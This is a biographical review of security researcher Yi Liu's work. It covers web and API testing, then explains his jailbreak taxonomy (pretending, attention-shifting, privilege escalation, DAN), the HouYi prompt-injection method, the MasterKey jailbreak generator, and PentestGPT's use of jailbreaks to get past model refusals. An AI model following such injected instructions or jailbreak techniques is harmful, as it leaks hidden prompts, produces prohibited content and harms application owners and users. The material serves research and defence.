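# Yi Liu: from software testing to the security of language models and AI agents

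## Education and research in software testing, 2016 to 2023

Yi Liu (Liu Yi in Chinese name order) is a computer security researcher who studies attacks on large language models and the software around them. A large language model is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to an input, called a prompt. Liu began in software testing and earned his doctorate at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. He is joint first author of two widely cited 2023 papers, one on jailbreaks of ChatGPT and one on prompt injection. He then worked at Quantstamp, and in 2026 he announced a move to a lectureship at Griffith University in Australia.

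A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer has set it to refuse. An LLM-integrated application is a product built on a language model. It puts a user's input into its own prepared prompt and sends the whole to the model. A prompt injection is text in that input that the model follows as an instruction instead of treating as data. Liu's most recent work deals with coding agents and agent skills. Coding agents are language models that can read files, run commands and change code on a user's machine. Agent skills are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that add an ability to an AI agent. Some of Liu's vocabulary comes from ordinary software testing. Black-box testing means testing a system only through its inputs and outputs, without seeing its code or internal prompts. Responsible disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those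 who can fix it before publishing the details.

His name is easily confused with those of other researchers. Yang Liu is his doctoral supervisor and a co-author of four of the five papers described below. Yepang Liu supervised his bachelor's degree. Yupei Liu, who also writes on prompt injection, is a different researcher. The author index entry *Yi Liu* distinguishes him from the many other researchers of the same name by his two universities and his ORCID, a researcher's identification number (0000-0002-4978-127X), and lists at least 57 papers by him between 2019 and 2025.

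### Contests, internships and crashing Mini Programs

Yi Liu says he studied computer science at Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen, China, from 2016 to 2020. His adviser there, Yepang Liu, leads the university's Software Quality Lab and lists software testing and analysis first among his interests on his page, *Yepang Liu*.

As a student, Liu did well in software testing contests. He lists the grand prize of the 2018 national contest, first among 3,243, and three 2019 championships at contests attached to the research conferences ISSTA, QRS and ICST. According to a SUSTech news report on the national contest's third year, Liu won the "developer's special award" in the finals, probably the same grand prize translated differently. SUSTech SQLab's *Awards Obtained by Our Group* also lists a first prize for him in the 2019 national finals, where his labmate Shuqing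 Li was champion. SUSTech described that year's contest as covering developer testing, mobile applications and web applications, with problems from open-source communities and software companies. The SQLab page confirms that Liu graduated summa cum laude in 2020, an honour given to ten students in a class of about a thousand.

In 2018 Liu worked as a developer at Amber AI and then as an intern at Baidu. From July 2019 to July 2020 he was a research intern at Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat. There he studied crashes in Mini Programs, small JavaScript applications that run inside WeChat. The monitoring system recorded millions of these crashes a day.

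In *Industry Practice of JavaScript Dynamic Analysis on WeChat Mini-Programs*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2020) tried to diagnose problems in Mini Programs with Jalangi, an academic tool for dynamic analysis, which examines a program while it runs. Before the program runs, Jalangi inserts small functions that report what happens at each point. It failed on many Mini Programs because it did not support newer JavaScript, its insertions made the code larger, and WeChat had, for security reasons, removed a built-in function that Jalangi needed. The team's modified version, WeJalangi, handled all 152 open-source Mini Programs in their sample, while the original could analyse only 56.

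They then looked for null pointer errors, which occur when code tries to use an object that does not exist. These errors made up more than 10% of the crash records each day in May 2020. The tool found one in each of six popular commercial Mini Programs, and Tencent's developers and testers confirmed all six. Three were new to Tencent, because the framework had caught the original exception and thrown an error somewhere else. Six bugs of a single kind are weak evidence of how much the tool would find in general. In the paper's case study, a person still had to click through a game to reach the crash.

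### The group at NTU

Liu began his doctorate at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in January 2021 and finished in September 2024, supervised by Yang Liu and Tianwei Zhang. Yang Liu is a full professor and, according to NTU's *Our People* page, executive director of the university's Cyber Security Research Centre. Zhang is an associate professor with a doctorate from Princeton and has been the centre's deputy director since 2024.

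Gelei Deng, a fellow doctoral student under the same two supervisors, became Liu's most frequent co-author on the papers they both became known for. Deng describes his interest as using AI and automated systems to attack AI and computer systems, so that security testing can run at scale. Yuekang Li, the other regular co-author, had a background in software testing. He received his doctorate from NTU in 2020 and worked there as a research assistant professor before becoming a lecturer at UNSW in Sydney. His UNSW page, *Mr Yuekang Li*, mentions a passion for applying testing techniques to different scenarios.

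### Testing websites by rewarding novelty

Liu's next major paper, *Automatic Web Testing Using Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021), presented WebExplor, a program that automates the clicking. The paper came out in March 2021, two months into Yi Liu's doctorate, and was presented at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Yan Zheng of Tianjin University and Yi Liu contributed equally, and Yepang Liu and Yang Liu were co-authors. WebExplor uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually learns to choose the actions that lead to more reward.

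WebExplor reads a page's address and its HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page. The team decided against screenshots because an animation can make one page look like two. Raw HTML has a similar problem, since adding a row to a table changes the code but not what a user can do on the page. A program that counted every variation as a new page would never finish. WebExplor therefore treats two pages as the same state if they share an address and their sequences of HTML tags are at least roughly 80% alike.

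The program extracts every element a user could operate on the current page (links, buttons, input boxes and selection menus). It picks one and, if it is an input box, types in a random value of the standard format. Then it examines the resulting page. A test case is a sequence of such actions, and it fails if the browser's console shows a JavaScript exception or the server returns an error code.

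The difficulty lies in the reward. A game has a score, whereas a website offers nothing to win, and the tester simply wants to see as many different states as possible because any of them may hide a fault. Zheng and Liu's answer was to pay for rarity. For every step from a page s′ through an action a to a page s, the program keeps a count N, which starts at 1 and goes up by 1 each time it takes that step. The reward is

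curiosity(s′, a, s) = 1 / √N(s′, a, s)

"Curiosity" here refers only to a bonus that shrinks as a step is repeated. If the program computes the reward before raising the count, the reward for a step is 1 the first time, 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 the second, 0.5 the fourth and 0.1 the hundredth.

The bonus alone would favor whatever is new on the current page, so WebExplor also plans ahead. It stores a value Q for each action on each page, equal to the immediate reward plus 0.95 times the best Q available on the page that follows. Suppose a homepage has two links. The program follows "Owners" for the fourth time, receives a reward of 0.5, and arrives at a page whose best action has a value of 1. The value of "Owners" becomes 0.5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45. It follows "About" for the first time, receives a reward of 1, and arrives at a page with no actions, so the value of "About" becomes 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 1. "Owners"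 now ranks higher, even though the program has followed it more often, because it leads to something unexplored. The program still chooses partly at random. Leaving aside a noise term in the formula, it would pick "Owners" about 61% of the time and "About" 39%.

Random choices make long paths hard to complete. A program that makes the right choice nine times out of ten completes a five-step path only about 59% of the time (the paper gives 53%, the figure for six steps). So WebExplor also keeps a map of every page and step it has seen. If two minutes pass without a new state, it finds the least-travelled step on the map, takes the shortest known route there and resumes exploring.

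The team compared WebExplor with three published tools and a random clicker on six open-source web applications, in 30-minute runs that were each repeated 15 times. On average, WebExplor covered 59.8% of the branches in the applications' browser-side code, compared with 53.2% for the best rival, and found 6.5 distinct failures, compared with 2.7. It had lower coverage than a rival on two applications, partly because some of their pages opened only after an input in an unusual format, such as a date typed as month and day with no separator. The rival tools got such inputs from hand-tuned models of the sites.

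Outside the benchmark, WebExplor found 12 previously unknown failures in a commercial platform of over a million lines of code, including one that publicly exposed the server's folder structure. The developers confirmed and fixed all 12. On the world's 50 most popular sites, WebExplor logged 3,466 failures, of which 1,889 were JavaScript errors and only 147 were server errors. The paper reports no confirmation from the sites' owners, and most of these failures may not have affected users. WebExplor also could not detect faults that raised no error, such as a page displaying the wrong content.

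### Flaws in web interfaces

Much of the web's traffic consists of programs calling one another through application programming interfaces (APIs). The most common style of API, REST, lets a caller create, read, update and delete records. Testing a REST API requires making calls in the right order. *Morest* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a demonstration pet shop, where a caller cannot order a pet until earlier calls have created it and marked it as available.

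Morest works out the order of calls from the service's published description, then corrects it using the service's responses. Yi Liu was first author, working with Yuekang Li, Deng, Yang Liu and engineers from Huawei. The description might suggest, for instance, that adding a pet depends on first looking one up, since both calls handle a pet record. When the service refuses to add a pet that already exists, Morest drops that link. The team found 44 bugs in six projects, including 13 that existing tools could not detect. By publication, developers had confirmed only two, both in Bitbucket, a code-hosting service.

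Morest detects bugs by the server's error codes, but a security hole may not produce one. In *NAUTILUS*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a vulnerability in BuddyPress, an add-on for the blogging software WordPress, that could let an ordinary user become an administrator through a chain of six calls without triggering a server error. They count Morest among the tools that would miss it. Older security scanners would miss it too, because they test one call at a time. Of the 609 published API vulnerabilities the team examined, 499 (82%) needed several calls.

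NAUTILUS adds notes to the service's description, recording which calls belong together and how to fill in each value. It first explores the interface to get as many calls as possible to succeed. Then it inserts attack inputs and looks for signs of a vulnerability other than a crash, such as a reply that contains more data than it should. In tests on nine real services, it found 23 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one in Atlassian's Confluence that let an attacker run code remotely and three high-risk ones in Microsoft Azure. The vendors confirmed and fixed all 23. According to the abstract, 12 received CVE numbers, which are identifiers in a public catalogue of security flaws; the introduction gives ten in one place and 12 in another.

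NAUTILUS covers flaws in how user input is handled, which made up 52.3% of the 609 flaws, but not others, such as broken access control. Deng and colleagues write that it can run with or without human involvement, but *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026) objects that testers must write the notes by hand. Yi Liu is fourth of the eight authors, and the order of names suggests that Deng led the work.

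### Regular expressions that stall a program

Liu had a smaller part in work on a different kind of weakness, called regular expression denial of service, or ReDoS. A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that software uses to check or search text, for example to decide whether a string looks like an email address. Some patterns can match the same text in many ways. A pattern that accepts any run of the pieces "a", "b" and "ab", for instance, can match each "ab" as either one piece or two, so thirty of them in a row allow 2³⁰ possible matches, more than a billion. If the text then ends in a character that does not fit, a typical matching engine may try them all before giving up, so a short input can tie up the machine.

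*Effective ReDoS Detection by Principled Vulnerability Modeling and Exploit Generation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector called RENGAR. Earlier detectors compared the alternatives inside a repeated group one by one. RENGAR also compares their combinations, so it catches the example above, where "ab" overlaps with "a" followed by "b" although no two single pieces are identical. The team also observed that a harmless part of the regex sometimes accepts the attack text early, so the slow matching never begins. They catalogued five ways this can happen, and RENGAR builds its test strings to avoid them.

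In a comparison with nine existing detectors, RENGAR flagged all 45,367 vulnerable patterns that the others had found between them and another 130,483, taking an average of 0.58 seconds per pattern. It also found 69 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 315 real projects; at publication, the maintainers had confirmed 47, and 21 had CVE numbers. The comparison cannot reveal vulnerabilities that all the detectors miss. *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (2026) tested five detection tools and one repair tool on more than 3,000 regexes from real software and still found significant gaps in most of the tools. Yi Liu is sixth of RENGAR's eleven authors; Xinyi Wang and Cen Zhang are joint first authors. His own list of selected publications includes the 2021 web-testing paper but not RENGAR or NAUTILUS.

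## First studies of jailbreaks and prompt injection, 2023

In early 2023, users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT were sharing jailbreaks online. Liu and his colleagues collected some and tested them much as they had tested websites and APIs, running each one many times under fixed conditions and counting the failures. They published the results in May and a paper on prompt injection in June.

### Testing 78 jailbreaks

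*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) classifies 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website that claimed to have the largest collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks. Each prompt is a template with a gap for the question the user wants answered. Three of the authors sorted the prompts separately, starting from eight patterns in an online guide. They then compared results, revised the categories and sorted the prompts again, ending with ten patterns grouped into three types.

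A pretending prompt puts the question into an invented setting, such as a role play or a scientific experiment. An attention-shifting prompt gives the model another task, such as continuing a story or translating a text, so that it answers the question in the process. A privilege-escalation prompt tries to remove the model's restrictions outright, for instance by claiming to put it into a special mode. Many of the 78 prompts combined types. Pretending appeared in 76, privilege escalation in 14 and attention shifting in five. The authors think pretending was popular because anyone can easily describe a scene, whereas a jailbreak built on translation requires two languages.

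The team wrote five questions for each of eight scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, 40 in total. Putting every question into each of the 78 prompts gave 3,120 combinations. Because the same input can produce different answers, they ran each combination five times on each of the two models behind ChatGPT at the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The resulting 31,200 queries cost $402.21. They judged by hand whether the answers broke the policy. They also put the 40 questions to GPT-4 five times each without a jailbreak.

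| Prohibited scenario | GPT-3.5 Turbo, jailbreak | GPT-4, jailbreak | GPT-4, question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| High-risk government decisions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fraud and deception | 87.7% | 76.5% | 0% |
| Violating privacy | 86.4% | 70.1% | 4% |
| Illegal activities | 86.3% | 69.6% | 0% |
| Adult content | 84.5% | 69.4% | 20% |
| Unlicensed legal, financial or medical practice | 79.3% | 65.9% | 4% |
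| Harmful content | 73.4% | 45.2% | 4% |
| All scenarios | 87.2% | 74.6% | 29.0% |

GPT-4 answered every question about political campaigning and government decisions without any jailbreak, so OpenAI seems not to have enforced its ban on these uses. These two topics inflate all three averages. Without them, GPT-4 gave prohibited answers to 5% of the plain questions and 66% of the jailbroken ones, compared with 83% for jailbroken GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was clearly harder to jailbreak, especially on harmful content. The authors suggest that it better understood the meaning of its output, but they did not test this.

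Some of the paper's summary figures are wrong or inconsistent. The text gives GPT-4's overall rate as 87.2%, but the tables show that this is GPT-3.5's rate. The introduction gives 86.3% for the whole study, but the combined counts for the two models give 80.9%.

Among the ten patterns, prompts that claimed to simulate a jailbreak succeeded most often, at 93.5%. Prompts built around a computer program succeeded least often, at 69.0%, because ChatGPT sometimes explained the program instead of answering the hidden question. This ranking is weak evidence of which patterns work best, because the attempt counts imply that only two of the 78 prompts simulated a jailbreak and only two used a program, and most prompts combined several patterns.

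The study also traced one family of prompts, known as DAN (for "Do Anything Now"), through several versions. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, and version 9.0, from March 2023, in all 200. The authors wrote that OpenAI had begun to block the older versions and that users had rewritten the prompt in response. They concluded that attacking a model was much easier than protecting it.

People post jailbreaks on such a site because the prompts have worked for them, so the success rates are for proven attacks and are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user's attempt would succeed. The authors wrote the test questions themselves. They acknowledge that manual grading is subjective, and had three people work separately to reduce the problem.

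Liu and colleagues also compared the strength of ChatGPT's restrictions on each kind of content with the penalties in US law, and found that they matched poorly. Harmful content was the hardest to extract, although the law they list for it carries only civil penalties, while wire fraud carries up to 30 years in prison. They called on OpenAI to match the strength of its restrictions to law and ethical standards, and to update its policies as the law changes. Liu and colleagues, who are not lawyers, acknowledge that the comparison is rough. The law they list for harmful content, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, mainly shields websites from liability for what users post. A developer may also have good reason to refuse harmful requests that carry no heavy sentence.

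### From web injection to prompt injection

The June paper, *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), examined products built on the chatbot instead of the chatbot itself. Liu, Deng and colleagues first tried known attacks on ten commercial applications, two from each of five categories such as writing assistants and business analysis. The attacks added a command to the input, inserted special characters to break up the prompt, or asked the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

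Almost none of the attacks worked on the ten applications. The paper's introduction counts partial success on two, but its results table marks three. The paper discounts all three because two were chatbots, which answer questions anyway, and the third was a web-page generator that produced the requested words inside a page.

One reason was that many applications treated the input as material to analyse. When a decision-making assistant was given a command as the "decision" to consider, it reworded the command and listed pros and cons. Other applications accepted or displayed only text in a certain format. Some worked in several steps, each with a time limit, so a manipulated answer could arrive too late to appear on the screen.

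The authors got around this with an idea from SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases. A careless website builds such a command by pasting a visitor's input, such as a name, between quotation marks. If the input contains a quotation mark, the database takes it as the end of the name and may read what follows as part of the command. An attacker can therefore enter commands where the website should receive only data, and use them to read or change records.

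An LLM-integrated application builds its prompt in much the same way. Liu and colleagues reasoned that the known attacks failed because they had no equivalent of the quotation mark. Asking a model to ignore the earlier text was too weak when the rest of the prompt was all about a particular task. An attacker needed text that ended that task, so that the model would read the next words as a new request.

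Their method, HouYi, builds an input from three parts. The framework looks like an ordinary request, so the application runs normally and its output keeps the expected format. The separator marks a break between the application's task and what follows. The disruptor contains the attacker's demand.

HouYi is a black-box method. It reads an application's documentation, tries example inputs and uses a language model to work out the application's purpose and expected format. It then writes an attack, sends it and has a language model assess the reply. If the attack fails, HouYi changes the framework and separator and tries again. Once an attack works, it keeps those two parts and tries another demand.

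Liu does not explain in his papers why he moved from software testing to language models, so any link between the two is an inference, but the papers support it well. Like Morest, his earlier tool for testing REST APIs, HouYi starts from a service's documentation and adjusts to its responses. The team extracted each application's REST API by hand so that HouYi could call it automatically. The jailbreak study also draws on software security and testing. It proposes classifying jailbreaks as a kind of malware, fitting them into existing categories of software vulnerability, and generating new ones with mutation operators, which make small changes to a test input. Deng and Liu pursued automatic generation in their next jailbreak project, MasterKey. Several co-authors also came from the testing work, including Yuekang Li, Yan Zheng, Yepang Liu and Yang Liu.

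### HouYi on 36 applications

The team ran HouYi on 36 applications, including the ten from the pilot. They set it five goals: revealing the application's hidden prompt, writing unrelated code, altering the output, writing spam and collecting personal information from users. They made five attempts at each goal, checked the results by hand and counted an application as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. By that standard, 31 of the 36 (86.1%) were vulnerable. In most of them, every attempt at every applicable goal succeeded.

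HouYi can be compared directly with the older attacks only on the ten pilot applications, and it succeeded on eight of them. Those eight include the two chatbots, whose answers in the pilot were discounted as normal behaviour. Writing code on request is arguably normal behaviour for a chatbot too.

According to the authors, three of the other five applications resisted prompt injection because they used specialised language models, which handled a single task such as customer service and could not take on a new one. A fourth parsed and reformatted the model's output before showing it to the user. The fifth combined a language model with speech generation and would have required an attack written specially for it. On this account, none of the five owed its resistance to a defence designed against prompt injection.

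The researchers tested three kinds of separator individually: special characters, a change of language, and wording that logically concludes the earlier task. Special characters were the least effective, partly because some applications filtered them out. Changing language worked on one application where the other two failed, and combining all three worked best.

The researchers reported their findings to the applications' developers, and ten confirmed them. Three allowed the paper to name them: Notion, a note-taking service with over 20 million users, and the smaller Writesonic and Parea. These confirmations are the strongest evidence in the paper, especially for leaked prompts, because a model asked for its hidden prompt may invent one, and an outsider cannot tell whether it is real. Writesonic's developers confirmed that the leaked prompt was real. The team also used it to build a copy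 of the service and found that the copy gave very similar answers. However, their example question, about the capital of the United States, would get much the same answer from almost any chatbot.

Parea was a free service that reworded users' questions to get better answers from ChatGPT. An attacker could use it to run any request at Parea's expense. The paper estimates the possible loss from the price of tokens, the pieces of words by which OpenAI charges. At 90,000 tokens a minute and $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, the cost per minute is

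90 × $0.002 = $0.18

and over the 1,440 minutes of a day,

$0.18 × 1,440 = $259.20.

This is what Parea would lose if an attacker used it at that rate all day unnoticed, but no such loss occurred. The paper's introduction warns of losses in the millions of dollars. At the Parea rate, running all 31 vulnerable applications continuously for a year would cost about $2.9 million.

Liu and colleagues then tested HouYi against six defences that developers were using at the time. Some rearranged the prompt, for example by repeating the developer's instructions after the user's input. Others marked where the input began and ended, with tags or random characters, or had a separate language model screen it for attacks. HouYi got past all six, but the paper gives no success rates for the individual defences, so it does not show how much each one helped.

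They also warned that their results might not be reproducible for long, because developers would add protection and the models behind the applications would change. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used HouYi to test models but found that scoring attacks through OpenAI's API was costly and often inaccurate. For attacks that altered the output, the researchers instead checked for a marker word at the end of the reply.

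### Citations and the state of the problem in 2026

OWASP and NIST have both cited Liu's work, as he says. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks. OWASP (2023) ranked prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications and included the HouYi paper among 12 reference links for that entry. NIST, the US standards agency, lists both 2023 papers among the references of a report on attacks against AI systems (NIST, 2025). These citations show that both bodies knew of the work, but they are little evidence of how much it influenced them.

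The success rates are now out of date because they apply to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the applications of 2023. The comparison with SQL injection has lasted longer, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has objected to it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar cure. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, regardless of who wrote each part. For this reason, David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

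The objection does little to undermine HouYi, which used the comparison to design an attack and did not claim that a matching defence exists. All six defences failed, as one would expect from David C's argument. David C accepts that marking out untrusted text can make attacks harder, but advises developers to assume that an attacker may gain control of the model and to limit the damage this could cause. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should not have access to tools that developers would not trust a stranger to use.

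OWASP gives similar advice in the 2026 edition of its list, which it describes as drawing on thousands of real security incidents (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection ranks first again. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, this rank reflects the judgement of security practitioners, and prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP explains the low count by saying that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones become public. This is plausible but hard to check, because the count would also be low if the danger were smaller.

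The main concern has shifted to AI agents, which act on what they read. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or document and waits for an agent to open it. Liu and colleagues knew of this technique in 2023 but left it out of their tests, in which the attacker always typed directly into the application. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Liu's later work on malicious agent skills deals with a related danger.

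Training models to resist known attacks has proved less reliable than it seemed in 2023, when the jailbreak study suggested that retraining a model on jailbreaks could eliminate them. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes research in which training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated. Liu's collection had a similar weakness, since 76 of its 78 prompts used pretending.

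Testing methods have changed too. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how well automated attack tools find weaknesses. It has 46 attack scenarios in ten real agent applications, covering tasks such as coding, banking and email. HouYi judged an attack by the application's reply, but an agent may report an action it never took, so GreyZone checks what the agent did, for instance whether it sent an email containing a customer's data. So far the team has published only two preliminary case studies, both with the same attack tool.

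It has become harder to agree on what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a White House report described a jailbreak of Fable, a model made by Anthropic. According to an account in *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026), Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but complied when the testers asked it to fix the code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to assess the report, said the model was working as intended, since fixing code is a defensive task. In 2023 Liu and his colleagues could grade an answer by checking whether it broke OpenAI's written policy, but that test gives no clear result when an answer can help both a defender and an attacker.

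## Automated attacks, penetration testing and the end of the doctorate, 2023 to 2024

The jailbreaks that users were sharing in early 2023 soon lost much of their effect. For *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the team tried 85 existing prompts on GPT-4 and got prohibited answers in only about 7% of attempts. The 78-prompt study a few months earlier had found rates between 45% and 70% on similar topics. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the new tests used the public chatbot services, which may filter what the model writes. Deng and Liu, the joint first authors, suspected that the companies had defences they had not announced. Further testing of the chatbots would need a steady supply of new prompts.

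### MasterKey

MasterKey is a language model that writes jailbreaks for other chatbots. The team made it by training Vicuna, a free model with 13 billion parameters, on existing jailbreaks and the results of trying them.

They then had MasterKey write ten new versions of each of the 85 prompts. For comparison, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an untrained copy of Vicuna did the same. The team tried every version with 20 prohibited questions on four chatbots, a total of 272,000 queries. The table shows how often the chatbots gave a prohibited answer, averaged over four kinds of content that all the companies banned.

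| Chatbot tested | Existing prompts | Rewritten by GPT-4 | Rewritten by MasterKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1% | 32.7% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4 | 7.2% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Google Bard | 0.4% | 2.1% | 14.5% |
| Microsoft Bing Chat | 0.6% | 1.5% | 13.6% |
| Average | 7.3% | 11.5% | 21.6% |

The untrained Vicuna averaged a success rate of only 1.4%, so most of the improvement came from training. MasterKey roughly doubled the success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The proportional gain was far larger on Bard and Bing Chat, which had resisted almost all the existing prompts. In a test on Ernie, Baidu's Chinese chatbot, translated prompts succeeded 6.45% of the time. The team kept this test small because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts.

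These rates include all answers that broke the rules, even incorrect ones, so they overstate how much useful help an attacker would have received.

The researchers reported their findings to the chatbots' developers, published only proof-of-concept examples and withheld their training data. NTU publicised the work in a press release on 28 December 2023, which contains Liu's clearest public statement about it: "we are attacking chatbots by using them against themselves." The release also says that MasterKey's prompts were three times as effective as those written by other language models (NTU Singapore, 2023). The paper's figures support that ratio only when MasterKey's prompts are compared with the existing prompts. They were a little under twice as effective as GPT-4's versions.

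Such a tool could help attackers. The release describes MasterKey as a way for hackers to outdo developers, and says it could produce new jailbreaks even after a developer had blocked the old ones. Deng responds in the same release that developers can use it too. He argues that manual testing is labour-intensive and may miss vulnerabilities, whereas automated testing "can ensure comprehensive coverage" of possible misuse.

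Deng makes a good case for developers having such a tool, but does not say how to keep a similar one from attackers. The results also fall short of the promised comprehensive coverage. MasterKey rewrote known prompts, and the authors found that a few very effective ones accounted for much of its success. A developer who blocked everything MasterKey produced could still miss a new kind of jailbreak.

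### PentestGPT

In a penetration test, security professionals attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. They gather information about the target, scan it, look for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them. Once inside, they see how much further they can get, and then write a report. The work needs experts and is hard to automate because a tester must keep deciding which of many leads to follow.

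In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of this a language model could do. Liu is the second author and describes himself as a core contributor to the software. The team released it free on GitHub, where more than 11,000 users have starred it. The paper appeared in 2024 at USENIX Security, a leading security conference.

The team first built a benchmark that gave credit for partial progress, because existing ones tended to score only the final break-in. It used 13 machines from HackTheBox and VulnHub, two websites where people practise hacking on deliberately vulnerable computers. Seven were easy, four medium and two hard. The researchers divided the standard solution for each machine into steps, such as finding open network ports or cracking a password, for a total of 182. Three certified testers then attacked the machines independently, and the team adjusted the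 steps where the testers found more than one valid route.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard each attempted the benchmark without any added software. Because these models could only produce text, a human expert ran each command they suggested and reported the result. The expert could correct commands written for an outdated version of a tool, but no other mistakes. GPT-4 broke into five machines and completed 95 steps. Bard broke into two machines and GPT-3.5 into one. None broke into a hard machine.

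The models were often good at single steps, such as running a scan and interpreting the output, but lost track of the test as a whole. A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and a single security tool may print thousands. As the conversation grows, early results no longer fit, including some that matter later. Models also give more weight to recent text, so they tended to keep working on one part of the target when a human would have tried another. The team recorded lost context, the most common cause of failure, 74 times in 195 trials. Wrong commands came second, at 55, and a few of them used tools that do not exist.

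PentestGPT deals with this by dividing the work as a human team would, between a leader who plans and juniors who each do one job. Each of its three modules has its own conversation with the language model.

The reasoning module directs the test. It keeps a tree of tasks, written as an indented list, which records what the test has found and what remains to be done. When a result comes in, the module updates the tree and checks that only the tasks at the ends of branches have changed. If the model has altered anything else, it must redo the update, which gives some protection against recording progress that the test hasn't made. The module then chooses the open task that looks most promising.

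The generation module turns that task into detailed steps and then into exact commands. It starts a new conversation for each task so that details from the rest of the test do not interfere. The parsing module shortens web pages, source code and the output of security tools before the other modules read them. A person still runs the commands, and can question the reasoning module or correct its tree.

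Breaking into one practice machine, for example, required noticing that two of its services shared the same files. GPT-4 on its own found a weakness in the first service but never connected it with the second. PentestGPT examined both services before concentrating on either, and made the connection.

PentestGPT running on GPT-4 broke into eight of the 13 machines, three more than GPT-4 alone, but into neither of the two hard ones. According to the paper, this was because the system organises what a model knows about vulnerabilities but adds nothing to it.

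The paper's headline figure, 228.6% more completed steps than GPT-3.5, is misleading. It seems to compare PentestGPT running on GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 on its own, so part of the gain comes from the better model. The paper reports a 58.6% gain over GPT-4 alone, but its step counts suggest about 45%. GPT-3.5 completed 42 steps, so a 228.6% gain would bring PentestGPT to 138, compared with 95 for GPT-4.

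The researchers removed one module at a time to see which parts mattered. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning module, which keeps a plan. Without it, PentestGPT completed about half as many steps as the full system, and fewer than GPT-4 alone. Removing the parsing module made little difference, because the version of GPT-4 they used could usually read the tools' output in full.

The models might have seen solutions to the benchmark machines in training. The team chose machines released after 2021 and asked the models whether they recognised them, but a model's answer to that question is weak evidence. A better check was a further test on ten machines from HackTheBox's active list, five easy and five medium. With five attempts at each, PentestGPT broke into four easy machines and one medium one. It succeeded in 17 of the 50 attempts, at a total cost of $131.50. (The paper's introduction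 says it solved four machines and a total in its results table says six, but the individual results show five.)

PentestGPT also solved nine of the 21 puzzles from picoMini, a hacking contest, and scored 1,400 points. The paper ranks that score 24th among 248 teams. The ranking is only a rough guide, since the puzzles were from 2021 and PentestGPT had five attempts at each.

The project depended in part on the team's jailbreak research. OpenAI's models sometimes refused to write hacking material, so Deng and colleagues say they used jailbreaks, citing Liu's earlier papers among others. PentestGPT raises the same worry as MasterKey, perhaps more sharply, because anyone can download it. Deng and colleagues say they promote ethical guidelines, work with security communities and monitor how people use the tool. These measures are of limited use once the code is public, because a user can remove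 the monitoring.

PentestGPT needed a person to run its commands and never broke into a hard practice machine. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

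Finding new flaws in real products remains harder. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that includes attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

### Comparing attacks and defences

By early 2024 researchers had published many jailbreak methods and proposed many defences, but had rarely tested them against each other. In *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested nine attacks and seven defences on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Vicuna and Meta's Llama 2. The paper appeared in the Findings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Liu's list of supervised students includes the first author, Zihao Xu.

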